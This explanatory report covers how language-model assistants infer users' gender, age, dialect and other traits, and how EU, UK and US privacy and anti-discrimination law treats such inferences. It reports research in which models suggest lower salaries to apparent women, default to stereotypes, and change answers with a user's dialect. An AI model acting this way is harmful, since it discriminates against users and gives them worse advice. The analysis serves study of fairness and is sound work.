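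The researchers built 1,000 test items along these lines, covering 12 kinds of trait, including age, income, health and personality. Six models had to infer the relevant traits from earlier messages and use them in an answer. On yes-or-no advice, such as whether to take up yoga, GPT-4o gave the intended answer 76.8% of the time, against 50% for random guessing. Models generally did better when told to decide which kinds of trait mattered to the question, guess only those, and then answer. This suggests that useful personalization doesn't require a full profile of the user.

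It is less clear that real users would have benefited. GPT-4o wrote the intended answers after seeing an invented profile, so a high score means a model's answers matched what GPT-4o predicted such a person would want. Human reviewers found 91.9% of the sampled answers consistent with the profiles and logically coherent, but the reviewers were not the people described. For example, an older user who loves dancing would have been better off with the club. Peng and colleagues warn that systems of this kind could spread stereotypes, and recommend restrictions to prevent this.

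Medicine provides stronger cases, where a trait can change which answer is correct. The normal range for haemoglobin, for example, is lower for women than for men. A woman who receives the men's range might worry about a healthy result, so an assistant that knows her sex serves her better than one that treats everyone identically.

### Less stereotyping, less personalization

Voice assistants can infer more about a user than text assistants can, because a voice carries cues to age and gender that a transcript lacks. Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight speech models could use those cues when they were relevant and ignore them otherwise, in *Personalization Without Stereotyping*. One set of health questions had different answers for women and men, and the researchers told the models to choose according to the speaker's voice. On average, the models chose correctly for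 82.6% of female speakers and 31.9% of male speakers.

Most of the models could tell the voices apart when asked to classify them, but they had trouble using that information to choose answers. Given only a transcript with no clue to gender, they still picked the women's answer 77.9% of the time, so much of their success with female speakers came from a default. Other research has found that models assume a male user. The default, and therefore the group it disadvantages, evidently depends on the subject.

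Stating the speaker's gender in words largely solved the problem, and the models then gave the right version to both groups. But in another test, where the models chose how a passage should continue and the speaker's traits were irrelevant, stating a trait made them choose the stereotyped continuation more often. The increase was 4.7 percentage points for women and 3.4 for men when gender was stated, and 20.1 points for older speakers and 9.2 for younger ones when age was stated. Among the eight models, those that stereotyped less by gender also tended to personalize less. The pattern for age was similar but weaker.

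A model can therefore look fair simply because it fails to detect the speaker's identity. Voxtral identified only 13.4% of older speakers as older from their voices, and its choices for them were almost evenly balanced. When given their age, it chose the stereotype 75.7% of the time. If such a model got better at inferring identity from voice, it could become more useful in a clinic but more prejudiced in other settings.

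This trade-off was a tendency among eight models tested with synthetic voices, and better training might weaken it. Ambilduke and colleagues propose that an assistant tailor answers to age or gender only when a user explicitly asks. That would prevent many unwanted stereotypes, but a user who doesn't know that haemoglobin ranges differ by sex has no reason to ask. A voice is also an unreliable guide to biological sex, the medically relevant fact, which the researchers note is not the same as the gender people hear.

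### How sure should an assistant be?

Eloundou and colleagues give one argument for ignoring a user's name and one for using it. Names don't reliably reveal a person's traits, but acting on a likely trait might make users better off on average.

Let p be the probability that the guess is right. A right guess gains the user b, and a wrong one costs c, both compared with a general answer that ignores the guess. The expected benefit of acting is

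p × b − (1 − p) × c

This is positive only when

p > c / (b + c)

Suppose acting on a right guess gains 1 and acting on a wrong guess loses 4. The threshold for acting is then 80%. If the assistant is 90% sure, acting gains 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 on average. If it is 70% sure, acting loses 0.5 on average.

Better measurement can improve the estimate of p, but b and c depend on what someone values. With b at 1, the threshold falls to 0.5 if c is 1 and rises to 0.95 if c is 19. A shop might count extra sales as the gain, while a patient would care more about avoiding a wrong answer. Someone who dislikes being guessed about might subtract 0.5 from the outcome whether the guess is right or wrong. In the original example, this changes the gain to 0.5 and the loss to 4.5, which raises the threshold to 0.9. Whoever sets b and c makes the value judgment, even if the result looks like a technical confidence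 setting.

The salary seeker gains nothing from a lower figure, even if the guess about her gender is right. So b is zero and the threshold is 1, which means no confidence short of certainty could justify acting on the guess. If the lower figure leads her to ask for less, a correct guess harms her, and more accurate guessing would make matters worse. Someone might reply that a modest request protects women from a hostile reaction. That would make b positive, but it would also mean deciding for her that avoiding hostility is worth the money.

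The average benefit can also be positive when one group bears all the errors. If 90 of 100 users belong to a majority group and the assistant assumes they all do, it is right 90% of the time, which is above the threshold of 0.8. The 90 majority users gain 1 each and the ten minority users lose 4 each, so the total benefit is 90 − 40 = 50.

This could happen with the speech models' health answers. With the same values for b and c, if the models acted on the voice, the average woman would gain 0.13 and the average man would lose about 2.4. In a service where 96% of users were women, the overall average would still be slightly positive. Checking the threshold separately for each group would reveal the problem, but whoever did the check would need to know each user's group.

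The calculation also assumes that the assistant decides whether to act on a guess. When a cue changes a salary figure without any explicit guess, there is no confidence score to compare with 0.8. A provider would have to measure the effect across many answers and correct it in training.

If the assistant can recognize that a trait matters, it can ask the user about it. Suppose the time and trouble of answering reduce the value to the user by 0.2, and the user answers truthfully. Asking is then worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and acting on the guess is better only if the assistant is more than 96% sure. For some users, having to disclose the trait would reduce the value by more than 0.2. For the blood test, the assistant could give both ranges and let the user pick the one that applies.

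## When does the law allow a trait to be inferred at all?

Privacy law can forbid a guess about a user before anyone weighs its benefits and harms. The most developed rules are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018. The GDPR regulates the processing of personal data, which includes collecting, analysing and storing it, but has no specific rule on guessing. A company needs one of the six legal grounds in Article 6 to process personal data. Article 9 bans processing sensitive data, such as data on health or religion, so the company also needs an exception to that ban. Users have rights to see, correct and contest what the company holds about them.

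The Court of Justice of the European Union, whose interpretation binds national courts, worked out most of the relevant rules in disputes about exam scripts, medicines and train tickets. None of these cases involved a language model, so applying them to the salary seeker's assistant relies partly on analogy.

### Is a guess personal data?

Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam and asked to see his script. The examining body refused, saying the script was not personal data. In *Nowak* (C-434/16, 2017), the Court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were both personal data. "Any information" includes opinions and assessments, and information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them.

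An examiner forms a judgment from what a person wrote, much as an assistant does from a user's messages. If the assistant notes that the salary seeker is probably a woman, the note is about her and may lower the figure she receives. The note would be personal data even if it were wrong, because otherwise the right to correct false data would be of little use.

The Court took a narrower view in an earlier case, *YS and M* (C-141/12 and C-372/12, 2014). People who had applied for residence permits in the Netherlands wanted to see the internal notes in which officials had analysed their cases. The Court held that the facts about the applicants were personal data but the legal analysis was not. An applicant could check the facts for accuracy, but the analysis only recorded how the authority had applied the law to those facts.

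A provider might use *YS and M* to withhold part of an assistant's hidden reasoning. It would have to disclose the inference "probably a woman" but could argue that the step from that inference to a lower salary figure was only its method. *Nowak* weakens that argument, because the figure is an assessment that affects her. But the Court distinguished *YS and M* and did not overrule it.

Even if the assistant writes nothing down, the GDPR applies when the model processes the salary seeker's message, because the message is personal data. It is less clear whether the pattern in the activations that corresponds to "female" is a separate piece of information that she can ask to see. Someone would have to build a probe to read that pattern.

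### When is a guess sensitive?

Article 9 covers data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It also covers genetic data, data about health, sex life or sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify someone. It does not cover gender, age, income, education or first language. The guess about the salary seeker's gender therefore needs only an Article 6 ground. If the assistant guessed her ethnic origin from the same message, it would also need an Article 9 exception.

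The Court has read the list broadly. *OT* (C-184/20, 2022) concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law under which an ethics commission published declarations of interests online, including the names of partners. Names are not on the list, but the Court held that it covered these ones because readers could deduce someone's sexual orientation from their partner's name.

In *Meta Platforms* (C-252/21, 2023), Facebook's owner had linked people's accounts to their visits to other websites and apps, some of which related to sensitive subjects. The Court held that such data are sensitive if they can reveal a listed trait, even if the revealed information is incorrect or the company was not seeking it.

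*Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024) involved a German pharmacy that sold non-prescription medicines through Amazon. The Court treated the order details as health data because they supported a conclusion about someone's health with some probability, even though the customer might have been buying for another person.

Under these rulings, the user's statement about her fever in the sick-leave request described by Monteiro and colleagues is health data. So is the software's conclusion that she may have an ongoing health problem, even though it might have been wrong. Jennifer Dickey, a privacy lawyer, writes in an opinion piece for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that regulators already treat health predictions based on shopping habits as health data.

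### Does Article 9 cover every chat?

If a model can find traces of religion, health or ethnic origin in almost any text, then almost any text could count as sensitive under these rulings. In *Meta Platforms*, the Court also held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together without separating them, the ban covers the whole set if it contains even one sensitive item.

Suppose that one message in 50 reveals a sensitive trait and that messages are independent of each other. The chance that a history of n messages contains at least one of these is

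1 − 0.98ⁿ

This is about 18% for 10 messages and about 98% for 200. A provider that stored each user's history as a single block would then hold sensitive data about nearly every regular user and would need an Article 9 exception for the whole block.

The strongest reason against the broadest reading is that each of the Court's cases involved a specific item, such as a partner's name or a medicine, from which an ordinary person could draw a specific conclusion. The Court did not hold that data become sensitive because a powerful model might find a faint correlation in them. Under such a test, the release of a better model could turn an ordinary chat into sensitive data.

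The evidence also gives some reason to doubt that just any text is enough to infer a trait on the Article 9 list. The traits that Neplenbroek and colleagues' strong model could guess from real conversations, gender and English proficiency, are not on that list. A provider can't rely too heavily on this result, though, because an assistant's memory can combine months of conversations and the Court does not require the guess to be right.

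Under *Meta Platforms*, Article 9 applies whether or not a company intends to infer a sensitive trait. Requiring intent would be simpler, but the Court's position makes sense because someone whose assistant reveals their sexual orientation to a family member on a shared account suffers the same harm even if the provider never meant to infer it.

On what seems the most defensible reading, Article 9 covers messages that mention or plainly imply a sensitive fact, and any sensitive guess that the assistant records or deliberately uses, but not faint statistical cues that nobody acts on. The Court could still interpret it more broadly, so a provider that relies on this reading takes a legal risk. Even this reading covers a great many chats, because people ask assistants about their symptoms, relationships and politics.

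### What ground does the company need?

Three of the six grounds in Article 6 matter most for a commercial assistant.

When the legal basis is consent, the user decides. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and users must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. In *Meta Platforms*, the Court added that users must be free to refuse processing the service doesn't need and still use the service. The company can offer users who refuse an equivalent alternative, if necessary for an appropriate fee. Specific consent to inferences is difficult to obtain because neither the company nor the user knows in advance what the model will infer.

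A contract with the user allows a company to process the data it needs to deliver what the user signed up for. The Court requires that the processing be objectively indispensable to a main part of the contract, and it doubted that personalized content was indispensable to a social network.

The third ground is legitimate interests, and the company is the first to decide whether it applies. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft from the board of EU privacy regulators, set out three conditions. The company must be pursuing a legitimate interest, it must need the personal data for that purpose, and the person's interests or fundamental rights must not outweigh the company's interest. The last condition is called the balancing test. A regulator or court can later reject the company's assessment, as the Court did with Meta's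 argument for personalized advertising. The Court found that Facebook's users could not reasonably expect the company to use their data in this way without their consent, even though the service was free.

Article 9 of the GDPR has exceptions for purposes such as medical care and research, and for data that people have manifestly made public, but a private chat is not public. It has no exception for ordinary contracts or legitimate interests, so a general-purpose assistant that sets out to guess a user's religion or health will usually need explicit consent.

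### Titles on train tickets

The closest case to an assistant that guesses gender is *Mousse* (C-394/23, 2025). SNCF Connect, which sells French train tickets online, required customers to choose "Monsieur" or "Madame". Mousse, an association that fights discrimination against LGBT people, complained to the French regulator, which rejected the complaint. The company argued it used the titles to personalize messages to customers.

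The Court found that a rail company does not need to know a customer's presumed gender to transport them, and that it could address everyone with a neutral greeting. SNCF Connect also pointed to single-sex compartments on night trains, but the Court replied that these could not justify collecting the titles of all customers, including those who travelled by day.

The company also could not rely on legitimate interests if it had failed to tell customers which interest it was pursuing, or had collected more data than was strictly necessary. Even if it met both requirements, customers' rights could outweigh its interests, particularly because of the risk of discrimination based on gender identity. The Court added that customers' right to object later is irrelevant to whether the company needs the data.

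Much of this applies to the user asking about salary. An assistant can suggest a figure from her job, experience and city, so it does not need her gender. Her sex would matter if she asked about a haemoglobin result, but guessing every user's gender because a few ask medical questions resembles the argument about night trains. The provider also could not justify an unnecessary guess by offering a setting that turns personalization off.

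Unlike SNCF Connect, which could delete a field from its form, a language model processes the "she" in a reference letter as part of reading it. A provider could reasonably argue that it cannot answer the request without processing the pronoun. That argument would not extend to storing "female" in memory, passing it to an advertising system or letting it lower the salary figure. *Mousse* is therefore a stronger objection to using and keeping the guess than to the model forming it.

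### Seeing, correcting and contesting a guess

Article 15 entitles people to a copy of their personal data, and since *Nowak* this should include guesses that a company has recorded about them. The right to take data to a competing service covers only data that the person has provided, so a user could move her chats to another assistant but might have to leave the first assistant's conclusions behind.

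*Deldits* (C-247/23, 2025) concerned the right to correct inaccurate data. Hungary had granted asylum to an Iranian trans man because of his gender identity, yet the asylum authority registered him as female. When he asked for a correction, the authority refused because he had not proved he had had surgery. The Court held that whether data are accurate depends on why an authority collected them, and that the authority had to correct an inaccurate record of his gender identity. It could ask for relevant and sufficient evidence but could not demand proof of surgery.

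If an assistant's memory wrongly describes a user as a man, *Deldits* supports a right to have the note corrected. A provider that uses gender only to choose a form of address would have little reason to ask for evidence beyond the user's word. If it used the note to choose a medical reference range, the relevant fact might be biological sex, so the same note could be accurate for one purpose and inaccurate for the other. This is a good reason not to keep a single "gender" field for every purpose.

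A correction may also fail to change the assistant's answers, since models sometimes favour a stereotype over the identity a user has stated. It is also unclear what makes a probability inaccurate. If the note gives a 70% chance that the user is a woman, the provider could call it a fair estimate even if the user is a man. *Nowak* offers limited help, since the Court observed that a candidate cannot use the right of correction to fix wrong exam answers. Those answers accurately record what the candidate knew on the day.

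Article 21 gives users the right to object when a company relies on legitimate interests. If a user objects, the company must stop unless it can show compelling reasons to continue. It must always stop if the objection is to direct marketing, including the profiling behind it.

Article 22 restricts decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A salary suggestion differs from that score, even if the user follows it closely, because she decides for herself what to request, whereas the lender was deciding how to treat someone else. Article 22 is more likely to apply if an employer lets the assistant choose whom to interview.

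### A right to reasonable inferences

These rights mostly let a user react to a guess after a company has made it. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued that this left people poorly protected, and called inferences "economy class" personal data. They proposed a right covering two kinds of high-risk inference: those that invade privacy or damage a reputation, and predictions or opinions that are hard to verify but affect important decisions.

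Before making such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it and why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the company's purpose. The company would also have to show that the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. People could then challenge an inference they considered unreasonable.

The salary suggestion itself could qualify as high-risk because it predicts what the user can ask for and affects an important decision. The provider would then have to explain in advance why a woman's name is an acceptable basis for suggesting a lower salary, which seems hard to justify.

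One objection is that someone still has to decide which inferences are "acceptable," and if companies write the justifications, they get the first say. Regulators could publish lists of unacceptable inferences, but then the lists would largely determine what is acceptable. Companies might also resist explaining their methods because these are trade secrets, a conflict that Wachter and Mittelstadt discuss.

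The proposal also suits a company that calculates a defined score better than one that runs a language model. A credit bureau knows that it is predicting default, but a language model picks up many cues at once, and no one can write a justification for each. Requiring a justification for each use, such as salary advice or advertising, would be more practical.

A further objection is that existing law already does much of this. The GDPR requires fairness, accuracy and a defined purpose, and in *Mousse* the Court asked whether gender was relevant to selling a train ticket. The gap that Wachter and Mittelstadt identified in 2019 has since narrowed. Their proposal would still add a duty to justify an inference before it affects anyone, which matters when users can't see the guess and so don't know to complain.

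### What the AI Act bans

The EU's AI Act bans one kind of inference instead of subjecting it to a balancing test. Article 5 prohibits systems that categorize individuals from their biometric data to work out their race, sexual orientation or sex life, what they believe about religion, philosophy or politics, or whether they belong to a trade union. The ban applies even if the person consents. Biometric data here are personal data from specific technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, whether or not they uniquely identify the person.

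A voice can provide such data once software measures its features. The ban would therefore cover a program that labelled callers by race from their voices, but not one that labelled them by gender or age, because neither trait is on the list. The speech models that Ambilduke and colleagues tested could infer a speaker's gender and age without breaching this provision, although the AI Act has separate rules for systems that categorize people by other protected traits.

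General voice assistants are a harder case because the Act defines a biometric categorization system by its purpose, which is to assign people to categories. An assistant built to answer questions does not obviously have that purpose, even if its activations encode a speaker's accent. The case for applying the ban would be much stronger if a developer instructed the assistant to infer each caller's religion and adapt its sales pitch accordingly. The definition exempts features that are ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons, but inferring religion to tailor a sales pitch would hardly qualify.

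The European Commission's guidelines on the bans, in discussing software that detects emotions, treat the rhythm of someone's typing as biometric data but not the content of the text. Guessing a user's race from written dialect would therefore fall outside the ban, though Article 9 of the GDPR could still apply. The distinction is hard to justify from the user's perspective, since Tonneau and colleagues found that written dialect alone could change a model's answers.

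The ban has had little practical testing so far. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, authorities could enforce the Article 5 bans from August 2, 2025, but about six months later none had announced any action under them.

### Changes under negotiation

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. These changes are not yet law. The governments of the member states agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, which expects to settle its own position in February 2027 (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). A separate part of the Omnibus, which changed the AI Act, has been in force since July.

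The Commission had wanted the definition of personal data to depend on whether each company could identify the person concerned. For companies that could not, this could have taken some guesses about users outside the GDPR. The CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank with support from companies including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, says lawmakers rejected the idea after the EU's privacy regulators objected. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, confirms that the governments' October position keeps the existing definition. The governments' first draft had also dropped proposed changes to Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups.

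The governments did accept a new article on AI, Article 88bis in their text. According to Cornelißen, it allows companies to process personal data on the basis of legitimate interests when they develop or operate an AI system or model. Providers often rely on that ground already, but its use for AI is legally disputed.

Critics and supporters disagree about how much this would change. In *AI* (2026), noyb, the campaign group founded by Max Schrems, calls the article a "digital expropriation" and reads it as assuming that a company's interest prevails whenever it uses data in the context of AI. If that reading is right, the balancing test would never prevent such use. CERRE welcomes a clear legal basis for training models but criticizes the Commission's version for leaving the "operation" of AI undefined. The missing definition matters here because operation could include inferring something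 about the person typing, whereas training uses data from many people to build a model.

Even a broad Article 88bis would provide a legal ground only under Article 6. A company could more easily defend guessing a user's gender, but it would still need an Article 9 exception to guess her religion. The Commission therefore proposed an exception for sensitive data that remain in an AI system even though the company does not aim to process them. A paper by the Council of the EU's presidency adds that the company would have to take appropriate measures and safeguards. Under the Commission's text, the company would have to avoid collecting such data and remove any it found. If removal took disproportionate effort, it would have to prevent the data from being used to produce outputs.

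This exception might solve the problem of stray health details in a training set. It would not help an assistant that tailored its answers to a user's apparent illness, because the illness would then affect the output. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) recommended adopting the exception. Latvia objected in comments to the Council of the EU that an exception for one technology would undermine the GDPR's principle of treating all technologies alike.

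The governments have already changed their position once. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported in April that they opposed the article on legitimate interests, but they accepted it six months later. The final text could change again, because *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) described groups in Parliament as still far apart in October.

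### The Council of Europe's draft guidelines

The Council of Europe is a separate organization of 46 states that administers Convention 108, a 1981 data protection treaty. The treaty's committee has been drafting guidance on language models that addresses inference more directly than the GDPR does. The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026, version of May 12) warn that apparently harmless data can act as proxies for sensitive traits, and that combining such data may amount to processing sensitive data even if nobody meant to collect any. The draft applies the principle of accuracy to inferences as well as stored facts, and says that inferences should stay within what people can reasonably expect.

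The May draft also says that a risk assessment does not make a practice lawful. A company that cannot reduce the risks enough may have to redesign or abandon the feature. That would give the balancing test some force before release, when individual users have no way to object.

A later version, dated August 26, is more specific about assistants. According to PPC Land's *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (2026), memory that persists between conversations should be off by default unless it serves a specified purpose and the company has reduced the risks. Companies should be able to find, correct and delete personal data in every layer of memory, including caches. The draft also recognizes that a system can process personal data in its intermediate steps even if none appears in the input or the answer. This comes closer than any of the Court's cases to covering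 a guess that exists only in a model's activations.

The guidelines would explain the treaty without creating new rights or duties. The committee's next full meeting was scheduled for November 17 to 19, 2026, but its published agenda did not commit it to adopting the guidelines then.

### California and Colorado

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, so much depends on the states. The California Consumer Privacy Act explicitly counts an inference as personal information if a business draws it to profile someone's preferences, characteristics or behaviour. Consumers can ask to see such inferences, including those drawn from public information, according to the IAPP piece. The state's attorney general took that position in a 2022 opinion, adding that a business need not reveal the trade secrets behind the inferences.

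The law's phrase about creating a profile fits an assistant's stored memory better than a momentary guess. A stored note that the user asking about salary is a woman would clearly help build a profile. If the assistant only guessed her gender and gave her a slightly lower figure, without keeping a note, she might have nothing to request.

California lets consumers limit a business's use of their sensitive information to certain purposes, such as providing the service they asked for. The business can start using the information without asking, because consumers have to opt out. The right also doesn't apply when a business processes the information without the purpose of inferring characteristics about the person, whereas in *Meta Platforms* the company's purpose made no difference.

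Colorado's rules explicitly cover "sensitive data inferences", which companies use to indicate someone's race or ethnic origin, religion, health condition, sex life, sexual orientation or citizenship status. Location data showing a visit to a mosque is not necessarily sensitive, but it becomes so if a company uses it to infer the person's religion. The company generally needs consent to do this.

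Short-lived inferences about people over 13 are an exception. The company does not need consent if its purpose would be obvious to a reasonable consumer and it deletes the inference within 24 hours, shares it with no one, and uses it only for the purpose it has disclosed. An assistant might therefore infer from a conversation that a user is Muslim, suggest halal restaurants, and delete the inference that day. Saving the inference to memory would require consent.

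Of the laws discussed here, Colorado's comes closest to separating making a guess from storing it and using it further. But it applies to inferences that a company uses to indicate a trait, so it may miss an assistant whose answers change with a user's dialect even though no one has asked it to identify anybody's race.

### Who holds the decision?

Under the GDPR, whether an assistant may infer a trait depends mainly on the trait. The user usually decides, by giving or refusing explicit consent, whether an assistant can set out to infer her religion, health or sexual orientation. For gender, age or income, a company can try to rely on its own balancing test, and the user's main power is to object. *Mousse* limits the company's freedom, but a regulator or court can apply that limit only after someone brings a case. Article 88bis would give companies a stronger legal justification for such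 inferences.

Where the AI Act's ban applies, the legislature has already decided, and neither the company's interests nor the user's consent can change that. This makes sense for a system that sorts people by race from their voices, since one caller's consent would do little for everyone else the system sorts. But it also means that a user who would welcome such a guess cannot have it.

Colorado lets users decide whether a company may keep sensitive inferences about them, but gives companies some freedom over inferences they quickly delete. California mostly lets companies start making such inferences and gives consumers a way to limit them.

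All these laws protect gender less than religion or sexual orientation, though the salary experiment by Born and colleagues suggests that a guess about gender can cost a user money. A legislature could add gender to the list of sensitive data, but a company might then ask for consent in a general notice, which the salary seeker might accept without reading. Her consent would not make the lower figure any less harmful to her. If the model never records a guess, she might have nothing to consent to and could still get a lower figure.

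## When is it unlawful to treat users differently because of an inferred trait?

Anti-discrimination law governs how a business treats people, whatever data it holds on them. It could therefore apply to the lower figure the assistant gave the salary seeker, even if the assistant never recorded a guess about her. It also prohibits sex discrimination, although the GDPR does not list sex as sensitive data. But legislators wrote most of these statutes for employers, landlords, lenders and shops, and each covers only certain traits, so finding a statute that applies to the lower figure is harder than showing that the figure is discriminatory.

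### Direct discrimination and intent

Under EU law, a business discriminates directly if, because of a protected trait, it treats someone less favourably than it treats or would treat another person in a comparable situation. The salary gap that Born and colleagues found between equally qualified men and women fits this definition closely.

In Europe, it would be a weak defence for the provider to say that nobody told the model to consider gender. In *Dekker* (C-177/88, 1990), a Dutch training centre refused to hire a pregnant applicant because its insurer would not cover the cost of her absence. The Court of Justice held that this was direct sex discrimination and that the employer was liable without proof of fault.

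British judges took a similar view in *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990). A council pool let people swim free once they reached state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr James and his wife were both 61, but he had to pay 75 pence while she got in free. The council only wanted to help pensioners, but it lost because he would have swum free if he had been a woman.

In both cases, people had set the rule, but no one chose the gap in a language model's salary advice, so a court might hesitate to call it direct discrimination. Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023) that direct discrimination can cover automated systems more often than lawyers have assumed. They seem right about the salary gap, since only the names and pronouns could have produced it.

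A single user would still have trouble proving her case because she sees only one figure. EU law helps by shifting the burden of proof to the provider once she presents facts that suggest discrimination. In *Danfoss* (109/88, 1989), employees could not tell how their employer had calculated their pay. The Court held that if women showed their average pay was lower than men's across a fairly large number of employees, the employer had to prove its pay system was not discriminatory. An audit using paired messages might shift the burden in the same way when a model is opaque.

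US law requires intent for disparate treatment, but not a hostile motive. In *Johnson Controls* (1991), a battery maker tried to protect any future children by keeping fertile women out of jobs that exposed them to lead. The Supreme Court held that the policy was sex discrimination despite its protective purpose, because it explicitly singled out women. But under *Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about hiring preferences for veterans, a neutral rule that hurts women is intentional discrimination only if someone chose it at least partly because of that effect, rather than merely knowing about it.

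A provider that learns of a salary gap and leaves its model unchanged could therefore argue that it knew about the harm but did not intend it. The user could answer that a model that gives a different salary figure when a pronoun changes is not applying a neutral rule. US courts have not settled which description fits a language model.

### Proxies and indirect discrimination

The missing articles in the salary seeker's message are a proxy, and most proxies raise a different issue from the pronoun. Suppose the model suggests a lower salary to anyone who leaves out "a" and "the". The rule is neutral, but it mostly affects people who learned English later in life. In EU law, a neutral rule is indirect discrimination if it puts people with a protected trait at a particular disadvantage, unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

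First language is not a protected trait in EU law, so she would have to connect it to ethnic origin. *Jyske Finans* (C-668/15, 2017) shows how hard that can be. A Danish lender asked a Danish citizen born in Bosnia for extra proof of identity because his driving licence showed a birthplace outside Europe's free-trade area. The Court found neither direct nor indirect discrimination. It reasoned that ethnic origin depends on several factors, so country of birth alone did not establish it, and that the rule did not single out any particular ethnic group. Non-native English speakers also belong to many ethnic groups. A claim would be stronger if tests showed that the model gave lower figures to people who wrote the way, for example, Polish speakers often do.

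If she overcame that obstacle, the provider would have to justify the effect. Giving useful salary advice is a legitimate aim, but giving someone a worse answer because she leaves out articles such as "the" does nothing to achieve it. A vague message is different because it gives the model less information to use, as Zhou and colleagues found. Even then, the assistant could ask a follow-up question, so a worse answer is not clearly necessary.

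The US test for disparate impact is similar. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary of changes to US credit rules, describes the version that applied to lending. A policy that disproportionately affected a protected group was unlawful unless it served a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet in a less discriminatory way.

### Accurate generalizations

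A provider might also defend the lower figure as realistic, since women earn less on average. American and European courts have rejected similar arguments. In *Manhart* (1978), the Los Angeles water department made female employees pay 14.84% more into its pension fund than men because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court accepted that difference but held that the department had to treat employees as individuals, since many of the women would not live as long as the average woman.

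*Test-Achats* (C-236/09, 2011) concerned an EU directive that let countries allow insurers to charge women and men different premiums if accurate data supported the difference. The Court struck down this exemption. It reasoned more narrowly than the American court, finding that an exemption with no time limit worked against the directive's goal of equal premiums. But from December 2012, insurers could no longer use sex to set premiums in new contracts, however good their data.

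Insurers could still use some factors that correlate with sex. In guidelines on the judgment, the European Commission allowed higher motor premiums for cars with larger engines, even if men drive more of them, because engine size is a risk factor in its own right. It did not accept a driver's height or weight as a basis for motor premiums.

This helps sort the cues in the salary seeker's message. Eight years of experience is relevant to pay even if men have more experience on average. A missing "a" or "the" is irrelevant, except perhaps for a job that involves writing in English.

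The cases do not require an assistant to always give every user the same answer. For example, a woman and a man who ask about haemoglobin are not in comparable situations, so giving them different reference ranges does not disadvantage either.

### Wrong guesses and other people's traits

Suppose a man's message reads as though a woman wrote it, and he gets the lower figure. Two cases suggest that EU law would protect him. In *Coleman* (C-303/06, 2008), a legal secretary said that her employer had treated her worse than other parents because her son was disabled. The Court held that the ban on direct discrimination did not require her to be disabled.

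*CHEZ* (C-83/14, 2015) concerned electricity meters in the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa. In a mostly Roma district, the power company had put the meters six or seven metres up on poles, where customers could not read them, while elsewhere they were at about 1.7 metres. Anelia Nikolova, a shopkeeper in the district, was not Roma, but the Court held that she could complain because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbours. It also treated the company's belief that Roma customers were tampering with meters as a sign that the practice might rest on stereotypes.

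Neither case involved a mistake about who someone was. But if liability depends on the reason for the treatment rather than the victim's own identity, a wrong guess should be no defence. The English Court of Appeal reached that conclusion in *Chief Constable of Norfolk v Coffey* (2019). A police force had turned down an officer with mild hearing loss because it feared she would become unable to do front-line work. She was not disabled, but the force had discriminated against her because of a perceived disability.

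California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination by businesses, expressly protects people who are perceived to have a listed trait or to associate with someone who does. Federal employment law is less consistent. In *Abercrombie* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an employer could be liable for rejecting a Muslim applicant over her headscarf even if it only suspected that she wore it for religious reasons. But some lower courts have dismissed claims from workers whose employers were wrong about their race or religion.

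The concept of perception is hard to apply to a model that never identifies its user. When answers change with dialect alone, as Tonneau and colleagues found, indirect discrimination fits better because it depends on the effect and does not require anyone to have perceived the user's trait.

### Does the law cover an assistant's answer?

In the EU, whether this is unlawful depends on the trait. Directive 2004/113 bans sex discrimination in goods and services available to the public. The ban should cover paid assistants. It probably also covers free ones, because the Court of Justice held in *Bond van Adverteerders* (352/85, 1988) that someone other than the recipient can pay for a service.

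The directive excludes media and advertising content, education, and employment. Private advice to one customer resembles a consultant's service more than a newspaper article, though a provider could argue that an assistant's reply is media content. If a court decided that salary advice fell under employment, a separate directive that bans sex discrimination in access to vocational guidance could apply. That wording fits a careers app better than a general assistant, and it is unclear whether "access" includes the quality of the guidance.

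EU equality directives cover religion, disability, age and sexual orientation only at work. They protect race and ethnic origin more widely, in goods, services, education, housing and work. An assistant that gave worse travel advice to users it took to be gay would not breach the directives, though it would break many national laws.

In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's system for showing job ads on Facebook had discriminated by sex. The institute's decisions are not binding, and job ads are more closely tied to employment than a chatbot's advice is, but the case did concern an algorithm that chose what each user would see.

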